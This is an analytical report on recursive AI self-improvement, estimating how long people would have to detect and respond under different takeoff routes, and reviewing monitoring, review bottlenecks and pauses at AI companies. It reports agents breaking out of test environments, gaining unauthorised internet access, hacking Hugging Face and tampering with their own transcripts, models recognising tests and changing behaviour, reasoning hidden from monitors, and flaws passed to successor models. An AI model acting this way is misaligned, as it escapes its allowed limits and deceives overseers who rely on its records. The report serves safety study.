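If AI does 90% of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Research may speed up more than that, because people can leave the automated tasks and concentrate on what remains. Tadepalli models this with two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

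With unlimited efficiency, the most research a company could do is

L ÷ (human share)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where L is the research that its people could do alone, and σ now measures how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. If 10% of tasks still need people and every task is indispensable (σ = 0), the ceiling is 10 times L. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 it is about 370 times L. The ceiling stays put unless AI takes over more tasks, so efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion. Capability alone can't either, because it spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

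Each kind of progress therefore has its own return to research effort, and both returns must exceed 1 for the loop to speed up. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research effort about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes about 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. The resulting capability return is 3.45, which means that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold. A twofold rise would be enough to keep the loop from fading.

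Both central estimates exceed 1, but the uncertainty is large. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and in another 37%, only the capability return did. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that the efficiency return is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. If he is right, the tasks that still need people are less of an obstacle than the cost of running the AI systems that do everything else.

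The model behind that conclusion leaves out compute for experiments, which is a large gap. It also includes the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to research only as a gain in efficiency. The capability estimate rests on 96 test tasks, most of them well defined. If the remaining human work is hard because it requires judgement rather than a lot of time, a growing time horizon could overstate how fast AI is taking over that work.

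### Data and narrow progress

Chan and colleagues project that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. AI systems can replace it in fields where they can check their own attempts, as R1-Zero did in mathematics. AI research is partly such a field, since an agent can change training code, run it and measure the result. Biology depends more on slow and expensive experiments in the physical world.

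The loop could speed up progress in some subjects but not others. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that most of the economy needs. The loop can run even if only the narrow skills improve. A company could see explosive progress in software efficiency, mathematics and programming while its models got better at managing people or treating patients at the usual rate.

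The choice of measure could hide this. Ord points out that the METR time horizon could in principle rise to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An infinite horizon would mean that a model never failed at the kind of tasks METR tests, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

Narrow progress is still dangerous if the skills include breaking into computers. But it would leave people with an advantage in some kinds of work, which they could use to supervise AI's work in the others.

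### Training runs that take months

In the 17-month example, the fifth doubling takes six weeks and the ninth takes two weeks, but a large training run lasts three months or more. Developers could get around this limit by repeatedly improving a finished model through post-training, or by using better methods to reach the same ability in a shorter run. However, if a method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a developer can train an equally capable model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but not both.

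Ord's analysis centres on this delay, the time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. He shows that progress can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers then let them do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead took 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on (two years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the times would still approach zero, but their total would grow without limit, so progress would not reach infinity by any fixed date.

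A fixed generation time prevents quality from becoming infinite in a finite period, but still allows extremely fast growth. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current quality. Starting from 1, quality rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. Because generations take time, Ord expects that if growth becomes faster than exponential, it will most likely not become vertical as it does in the simple equation.

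He also expects generation time to reach a minimum. Rewriting a scaffold takes seconds, but a scaffold is a small part of the system, and the gains run out if the model inside stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades.

The most likely path he describes begins at the pace of human research. Growth accelerates as AI shortens the loop, then settles at a much higher but constant percentage rate once the loop can't get any shorter. Progress finally levels off as the software approaches some ceiling. Nobody knows how far away that ceiling is, and it could be well below the highest possible intelligence, because even the best possible neural network on today's kind of chip might be far from the best possible mind.

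### How strong is the loop today?

The growth model begins at full automation, which has not happened. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial loop of 2026 is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. They measure the ability of models with Epoch AI's capabilities index and multiply three quantities:

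return to research × rise in research productivity per index point × index points gained from more efficient software

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The group sets the return to research, which corresponds to r, at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. To sustain acceleration, those points must double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Based on engineers' reports, the group estimates that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Doubling efficiency therefore raises research productivity by only about 50%, and the loop by itself would fade.

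The margin is small compared with the uncertainty. If the return to research were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the loop would already exceed it. The comparison is rough, because Cunningham and colleagues include compute in research effort and Ho and Whitfill count only people. The return could also be lower. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return could be below 1 and the threshold higher.

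Cunningham and colleagues also find that the 9% figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the group wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled also points to a stronger loop. But Anthropic was adding staff and chips at the same time, so the finding doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without them.

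Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may later drop back below it. If training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, for example, but the chip's top speed limits the gain. Designing a new architecture has far more room for improvement but is much harder to check.

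### The case for lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models, argues that friction will grow along with the effort to improve AI, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He accepts that AI now improves AI, and he expects rapid progress for a year or more, which he thinks could produce a replacement for most remote workers.

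His main argument is that agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers have to make a leading model good at many things at once. He thinks more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs, but it never changed his job. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment fits his description well, since its methods did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

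Lambert also doubts that a company could use thousands of agents on the same problem, because similar models tend to have similar ideas. One researcher can direct three or four agents productively, few can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. In the growth model, this means λ is well below 1. If λ were 0.5, r could exceed 1 only if β were below 0.5, so ideas would have to get harder to find much more slowly than in Chan and colleagues' example. The limits of human supervisors matter less as AI takes over planning, but Lambert expects AI planners to run into the same problem.

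The last source of friction Lambert describes is political. People decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of them to run experiments from start to finish. Lambert thinks this would slow the loop only slightly. Competition could weaken the effect further, because a company that trusted its agents with more compute might pull ahead.

A reader of Interconnects who expects a rapid explosion answered an earlier version of the argument by separating engineering from research. The reader suggested that once AI can do all the engineering, people without AI help might need about five more years to automate the rest of AI research. If so, Lambert could be right that today's agents lack research judgement, but automated engineers could still help produce systems that have it sooner. The disagreement is then over how much automated engineering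 would speed up the search for new ideas. The compute bottleneck matters here too, because many of those ideas need large experiments.

The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is compatible with both views. Lambert expected a large step from "polishing the entire AI workflow", which would raise the pace once, after which it would level off. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace after the easy gains in coding and infrastructure were used up.

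A one-time speed-up could still be very large. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and then never accelerated it again, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

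## How much time would each route leave?

The usable time on each route is the oversight window minus the delays in detection, decision and action. Estimating it requires choosing a first sign and a point of no return. The results are worked examples rather than forecasts, but they show which delays matter most.

### A training run that somebody is watching

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days on a fixed set of chips, and a dangerous skill is equally likely to appear on any day. Suppose also that the danger becomes irreversible on day 90, when the company starts using the finished model inside its own networks. The window for oversight then lasts between 0 and 90 days, or 45 on average.

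If the company tests the model every 30 days, it notices the skill 15 days late on average. If a decision again takes 21 days and stronger containment takes 10, the delays add up to 46 days, slightly more than the average window. Weekly tests would cut the average delay in noticing the skill to 3.5 days and leave about 10 days to spare.

The company saves far more time if it stops the run first and debates afterwards. The weights change only while the training program runs, and the program regularly saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint. Engineers can halt the run at any checkpoint or return to an earlier one, and the model learns nothing more while people discuss what to do. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automatic monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.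 If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately. The decision then takes half an hour instead of three weeks, and the repairs use up none of the window.

Monitoring takes extra compute, and a stop order can fail. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, which would stretch a 90-day run to 108 days on the same chips. OpenAI paused training again in September after a model escaped from a restricted environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. A pause also doesn't undo anything the model has already done outside the run.

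A model can also learn a lot between two tests. On Ho and colleagues' scale, ability grows with the logarithm of training compute. With fixed chips, compute is proportional to the number of days the run has lasted, so between day a and day b

gain = 0.168 × ln(b ÷ a)

From day 60 to day 90 the gain is about 0.07 units, roughly what the best models normally gain in six weeks. The formula treats partly trained models like finished ones, which is only roughly right.

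Some companies have scheduled tests by compute instead of by date. According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic began in 2024 to require a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of post-training improvements. If a developer applied only the fourfold rule within a 90-day run and tested on the last day, the previous test would fall on about day 22. The model would gain 0.23 units between the two tests, or five months of normal progress. Anthropic doubled the time limit from three months to six because the faster schedule made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so trying to detect problems sooner may also mean detecting fewer of them.

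Single skills can appear much faster than the average suggests. The Pythia models went from almost no ability to copy a sequence to having learned the skill within 1,000 of their 143,000 training steps, which is equivalent to 15 hours of a 90-day run. AlphaGo Zero took about 25 hours to go from the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best, so a weekly test could have missed the entire improvement.

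Runs are getting longer, which gives people more days in which to intervene. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms and overtake one who began too early. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the longest worthwhile run is

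1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years

or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach this limit around 2027.

### When there is little to see beforehand

Byrnes's scenario could leave no time for oversight, since the first impressive result and superintelligence might come from the same run of a couple of weeks. If the first sign came on day 7 and the point of no return on day 10, a well-timed weekly test could still catch it, but three weeks of discussion would take too long. A small group would also have little reason to run safety tests on a system that had never done anything impressive.

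Outsiders would get few warnings from customers or accidents. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that developers would probably not deploy the new kind of AI before it was superhuman. They would not need to earn money from it because it would take so little computing power, and their engineers could build a much better version instead of preparing the current one for customers. His upper estimate of two years starts when the approach still seems irrelevant, so even if development took that long, the window might cover only the last part of it.

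He concludes that researchers should work out alignment methods and test procedures before the approach looks important. The delays would then occur before the window opens, which is the only way to cope with a window of nearly zero. He also rejects waiting for the new AI to help, because he thinks that by the time it could do useful alignment research, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier.

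### One model after another

When people lead the work, they can test each new model before they build the next. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours. Progress was fast, but people had months to examine each model.

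One way to estimate the window is to measure from when a model can complete a day's work (8 hours) to when one can complete a month's (167 hours). A model that can do a month's work might carry out whole research projects, which would turn the human-led route into self-modification. Going from 8 to 167 hours takes 4.4 doublings of the time horizon. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forecast, gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and four months since 2024. The window would last about 31 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 18 if it doubles every four. The slower rate is the better guide to the human-led route because AI systems did a growing share of the work in the later years.

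Anthropic's reporting schedule gives an idea of the delays. Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the information in it may be up to 30 days old. A change that just misses one report could therefore go unreported for seven months. A review by outside experts, if there is one, adds about another month. Suppose a government then takes six months to decide on a response and companies take nine to carry it out. The total would be 23 months, which leaves 8 of the 31. At the faster rate, the response would come more than five months too late.

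Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than the models it has already publicly analysed. This would remove most of the seven-month wait, but the 30 days begin only after the company has recognised the greater risk.

A new method could drastically shorten the human-led window, and past trends in language models would then be little help in estimating the time left. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. A team of 30 could do that in about a year if they could divide the work perfectly.

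### A three-month review against a shrinking doubling time

In Chan and colleagues' example of fully automated research, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If a three-month review starts with the first doubling, the software becomes about 1.6 times as good before the reviewers finish. If the same review starts with the sixth doubling, 14 months in, the software becomes about 12 times as good. To limit the improvement to 1.6 times again, reviewers would have to finish in about three weeks at the sixth doubling and ten days at the ninth.

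These dates depend on what "doubling time" means. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the start, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, because growth speeds up along the way, and the equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. The two definitions give dates more than two months apart, which is nearly the length of the review.

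Suppose the window starts when the pace of progress has doubled and ends when it is ten times the original pace. On Chan and colleagues' figures, these points come about nine and a half months and 17 months after full automation, so the window lasts seven and a half months. Anthropic's routine reports and outside review could take up all of it. An urgent analysis might take one month, a decision two and the response three, which would leave six weeks. If the window started at full automation instead, it would last 17 months. But if automation began with a jump to twice today's pace, both windows would be half as long.

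The effect of the review depends heavily on whether research continues during it or has to wait. A fixed delay rules out infinite progress by a fixed date, but growth can still be very fast. In the model Li and colleagues use, the number of completed doublings is multiplied by r in each delay period in the long run. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, software that had doubled 10 times would have doubled about 14 times three months later. A compulsory review would let people examine each generation, but the steps between generations would keep growing. Ord warns that such large jumps between releases would keep society from learning from the harm done by less powerful systems.

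Giving oversight a larger share of the workforce might not solve this. In another of their models, Li and colleagues assign a fixed share of effort to oversight. They find that whether oversight keeps up in the long run depends on how strongly each kind of work builds on earlier progress, and that the size of the share affects this only in a borderline case. A larger share could still help during a window of a few months.

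People also need time to deal with warnings that automatic monitors have correctly raised. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls this the time to review and patch, and points out that AI agents can keep acting during it. Review teams are small and can't grow quickly in an emergency. If a team can clear 200 warnings a day and agents set off 150, no backlog forms. If the company doubles the number of agents, 300 warnings arrive each day. After ten days the backlog is 1,000 and a new warning waits five days.

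Long training runs would slow the loop, though probably less than their current length suggests. If algorithms improved at ten times the rate in Epoch AI's calculation, the longest worthwhile run would shrink from 8.6 months to about one month.

### Why a fast laboratory need not mean a fast world

When one part of a job speeds up, the other parts limit the total. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

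speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If coding takes 80% of a project's time and human review takes 20%, AI that makes the coding ten times as fast makes the whole project about 3.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only five times as fast. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where staff also have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Chips and experiments can limit all three routes, though these limits would mostly not apply to Byrnes's method. Anthropic lists chip production, the growth of electricity grids and the speed of connections between chips as possible constraints.

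Human review is a bottleneck that also serves as a safety check. Anthropic already uses Claude to look for defects in proposed code changes, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These checks are useful alongside human review, but if a company used them to replace human reviewers, research would speed up and the people responsible would understand less of it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) includes time among the conditions for meaningful human control, because authority to intervene is worth little once intervention can no longer change the outcome.

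An AI company could reach ten times today's pace of research while most people's lives changed far more gradually. If a drug needs two years of research and eight years of trials and approval, making the research 100 times as fast still leaves a little over eight years. Anthropic notes that more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. Chan and colleagues add that new technologies may need scientific experiments, supplies of special materials and regulatory approval.

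This does not guarantee a long oversight window. An AI could copy its weights or tamper with its successor's training as quickly as work moves inside the laboratory, while many defences depend on slower work outside it. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Computer security already has a milder version of this problem. In its first weeks of use in a security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them became harder than finding them.

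### Is a slower transition safer?

The main argument for a slow takeoff is that people can learn from failures while the systems are still weak enough to correct. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of jailbreaks, or ways to get around a model's safeguards. Developers can fix a jailbreak in the next version as long as the current version can't do irreparable harm, but in a fast takeoff they might get only one chance.

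An incident in 2026 shows how this can work. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. People could still investigate, and OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring. If the agents had been much more capable, the first serious incident might have left nobody able to investigate or respond.

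The main objection is that a longer transition gives more groups time to build dangerous systems. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 26% with 30 models and 87% with 200. To keep that chance at 26% with 200 models, developers would have to cut the risk per model to about 0.15%. Real risks would not be independent, because many models share the same design, so one flaw could affect all of them and one good fix could protect them.

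The objection is strongest for abilities that become dangerous at a fixed level, such as help with making a biological weapon. More groups will reach that level as time passes, and defences have to improve before they do. A fast takeoff would put the leader further ahead but would not stop other groups from reaching that level. The larger lead helps if the leader uses it to protect others, but it adds a danger if the leader abuses it or loses control of its AI. A slower transition seems to lower the risk of losing control of frontier AI, provided people use the extra time.

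Byrnes doubts that intermediate systems would prepare the world enough. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that even if mediocre human-level AIs were in wide use for five years, a far more intelligent one could still outcompete or defeat them all when it arrived. Spreading the transition over more steps helps only if the steps are small enough for defences to keep up, and he does not expect them to be.

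### Spending a lead

A leading developer can create extra time by pausing, but no more than the length of its lead unless its rivals slow down too. In late 2025 the ten best released models were less than five months of progress apart. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. Byrnes thinks that in his scenario a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy and one group far ahead, and would gain months at best.

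Anthropic has made a limited promise to delay its AI development if it is well ahead of competitors. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, an AI that crosses its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to judge whether it does.

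The best moment to pause is hard to choose. In Chan and colleagues' example, a four-month lead amounts to less than one doubling of software quality at the start, but more than four doublings between months 13 and 17. A leader that waits to pause can study a more capable system in the same four months, and may get more help from it, but faces a greater risk if containment fails. Ord also expects a widening gap to make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

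Competition makes pausing difficult even when a company is worried. After OpenAI's pause in August 2026, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company stopped development altogether. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads, and that the least cautious developers might catch up. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The argument is reasonable for a long pause, but a company with a real lead could pause for a few weeks to make urgent repairs without losing it.

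A pause can also make later progress faster, because chips may accumulate while developers wait and then all be used at once. *Takeoff* replies that manufacturers would make fewer chips if data centres stopped buying, and that safety research could advance in the meantime. The first point holds only for a long pause. During a pause of a few months, companies could stockpile the chips, so a leader would have to finish its safety work before switching them on.

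### The windows compared

These windows include any time needed for detection, decision or action. They all depend on the assumptions above, and the row for Byrnes's method also depends on an algorithm that nobody has found.

| Route | What starts the window | What ends it | Likely length | What sets the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with today's methods | A dangerous skill that a test could reveal | The company puts the finished model to work | 0 to 3 months, 45 days on average | The length of the run and the day the skill appears |
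| Training with Byrnes's method | The first impressive result | Superintelligence | Days to months, at most 2 years | The research and training still needed |
| Human-led | A model that can do a day's work | A model that can do a month's work | 18 to 31 months, much less with a new method | The pace of new ideas, chips and experiments |
| Self-modification | The pace of progress has doubled | The pace is ten times the original | About 7.5 months, or 17 if full automation counts as the first sign | The returns to research, the starting pace and any compulsory delay |

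## Would people see enough to use the time?

A window of several months is of little use to people who can't tell what is happening inside an AI company or can't stop it. The three routes produce different kinds of evidence, and most of it gets harder to use as AI does more of the work.

### What each route shows an overseer

During a training run, an overseer mostly sees the loss and the results of tests on saved checkpoints. Both are easy to read, but a falling loss may not reveal a new skill, and a test covers only what somebody thought to ask. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects evidence that models often recognise tests. When researchers showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro transcripts of tests and of real use, its accuracy was equivalent to picking out the test from a random pair of one test and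 one real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test in about 1% of transcripts. Probes, which measure signs of a concept in a network's internal activity, detected awareness of the test in 29%. Someone who read only the text would have missed nearly all of those cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misbehaviour rose modestly, so some of the model's good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

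On the human-led route, a researcher explains an idea to colleagues and writes code that they can check line by line. The code doesn't show what a model trained with it will be able to do, but colleagues at least know what has changed and why. Outsiders used to learn about many such ideas from published papers. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) describes a shift away from open research at several companies, which leaves outsiders with less to read.

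Self-modification can leave more records than the other routes, because a company can log every command an agent runs and every line it writes. But programmers and their agents already make far more code changes than anyone can follow. According to Anthropic, they recorded about a billion on GitHub, the main website for sharing software, in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

A record helps only if somebody looks at it. In July and August 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models had broken out of the test environment. The two companies affected did not notice until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. The evidence had existed since each incident, so any time available for responding was already passing before anyone knew about it.

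### More code than people can review

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024. If checking a line takes as long as it did then, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code now needs eight. The company can let changes wait, review them less carefully or find another reviewer.

Claude now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which human engineers had let through, so it is clearly useful as a second check. This result doesn't show that Claude could replace human review, because it doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch Claude would also find. And if such bugs were as common per line as before, more than five times as many would still get through in eight times as much code, even with Claude catching a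 third of them.

Anthropic says the rate at which its staff correct Claude or take over from it has fallen steadily for a year. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Better work probably explains most of that rise. But the success rate could also rise if people stopped noticing mistakes, because a session counts as a success only if another Claude model judges that the user didn't need to correct Claude. Lermen expects people to check less after the first few rounds of good results, as researchers have found with other kinds of automation.

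People also learn less when they check less. Remarks that Anthropic published from its own staff give some support to Chan and colleagues' concern about lost expertise. One employee had not written any code for about five months. In another remark, an employee describes days when everything breaks and they no longer know what they have been doing. In a third, an employee misses the small favours that colleagues used to ask of one another. Those requests also told people what their colleagues were working on, and people lose that source of knowledge when an agent helps instead.

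### More research than people can read

Lermen imagines 10,000 automated researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people working full-time would read, at 250 words a minute, about 10⁸ words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the number of agents grows with it, the share they could read would fall to about one in a million after four years.

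These agents would write almost without pause, so the estimate is high for a smaller operation. Chan and colleagues put a researcher's working day at 500,000 tokens. At that rate, the work of 10,000 human researchers would come to 5 billion tokens a day, and the same thousand readers could cover about 2% of it.

Nobody has to read everything, of course. The head of a human laboratory doesn't read every notebook either. Random checks find common faults quickly, but they can take a long time to find rare ones. Suppose agents complete 100,000 tasks a week, ten of which contain a serious hidden flaw, and people examine 1,000 tasks chosen at random. Even if they recognise every flaw they see, their chance of finding at least one in a given week is

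1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

so they would wait more than ten weeks on average. In the earlier example of a window of seven and a half months, with two months for a decision and three for a response, that wait would use up nearly all the remaining time.

Automatic monitors can check everything. Google DeepMind has proposed a hierarchy in which monitors that need little compute pass uncertain cases to more capable ones, and people see only the cases that remain unresolved. If a monitor recognised 80% of flaws and its mistakes were independent, it would almost certainly catch at least one of the ten flaws. But it would catch none if all ten were of a kind it couldn't recognise, and people would receive a reassuring summary. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI systems as an unsolved problem.

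### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can check this text for signs of trouble before a model acts. The text may also show why a model did something, which a log of its actions often can't. But it does not always match the computation that produced the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve some hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely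 tracks improvements in pretraining.

If that relationship holds, some visibility will disappear as a side effect of ordinary progress, and care in the later stages of training won't fully prevent the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune, for example, that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. That helps keep models honest in what they write, but they may still leave out important steps.

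Automated research could make the problem worse. Lermen points out that an AI assigned to make models more efficient might choose designs that reason in internal numbers rather than words. A human team could make the same choice, but its members could argue about the loss of visibility first. OpenAI has since suggested that the first safety check shared by AI companies should measure how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has not yet specified what a model would have to do to pass.

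### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

A model that helps build its successor may write some of the training data, grade practice answers or change the training code. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could "poison" the successor through this work. Flaws could also pass to the successor without deliberate sabotage. For example, if a model tends to accept confident-sounding answers when grading, its successor may learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

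Anthropic considers it possible that the rare misbehaviour of today's models will become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. That depends on whether each round of development adds more of a fault than it removes. A fault that affects 1% of a model's work would affect 7.6% after five generations if each generation made it 50% more common, and 0.3% if each made it 20% less common. Without a precise way to measure the fault, the two cases would be hard to tell apart early on, when the rates would be 1.5% and 0.8% after one generation and 2.3% and 0.6% after two. Nobody has published such a rate for frontier models, and Anthropic says people may be unable to build the tools that would show which way the trend is going.

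On the human-led route, people may have months of experience with one model before its successor is ready. In a fast self-improving loop, a fault could pass through several generations of models before anyone traced it to its source.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had a much clearer sign on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. The company stopped the run.

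OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough to continue. It rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the incident exposed a gap in its network controls.

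OpenAI then extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, and announced the decision on September 25. According to IANS, the pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, describes resuming frontier training with stronger defences. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running during the pause.

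The response appears better than the one in July. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That summer, the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and had put its largest training run on hold.

OpenAI planned a new training run instead of restarting the one that had led to the September incident. The original training already penalised such escapes, but that evidently had not been enough, so the new run would include more measures to keep the model on task. Starting over used more computing time, but it avoided building on a model that had already learned the unwanted behaviour.

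Other changes followed over the next two months. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that frontier models no longer have internet access during training. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitoring now covers all internal uses of models that involve tools, because isolation alone had proved insufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

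After its kill switch reportedly failed in September, OpenAI also built a faster way to stop model output. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research job's model output now stops within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The 35 seconds start only after people give the order to halt. Under OpenAI's August rule, up to an hour could pass between the first detection and that order. At Lermen's 1,000 tokens a second, one agent could write 3.6 million tokens in that hour, but only 35,000 while the halt took effect. For most warnings, faster decisions would save more time than a faster switch. For internet access, the automatic stop avoids the delay because a company can decide in advance that any connection is a reason to stop.

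The September incident was relatively easy to detect because a connection to the live internet leaves a record and the rule against it is clear. A hidden ability or a subtle flaw in a successor's training data might not set off any alarm. Nobody can say how much time to intervene remained when OpenAI stopped the run, since nobody knows what would have made the outcome irreversible.

OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In August, Anthropic had seen no need for such a pause. But after its own incidents, it suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, 北京商报 reports.

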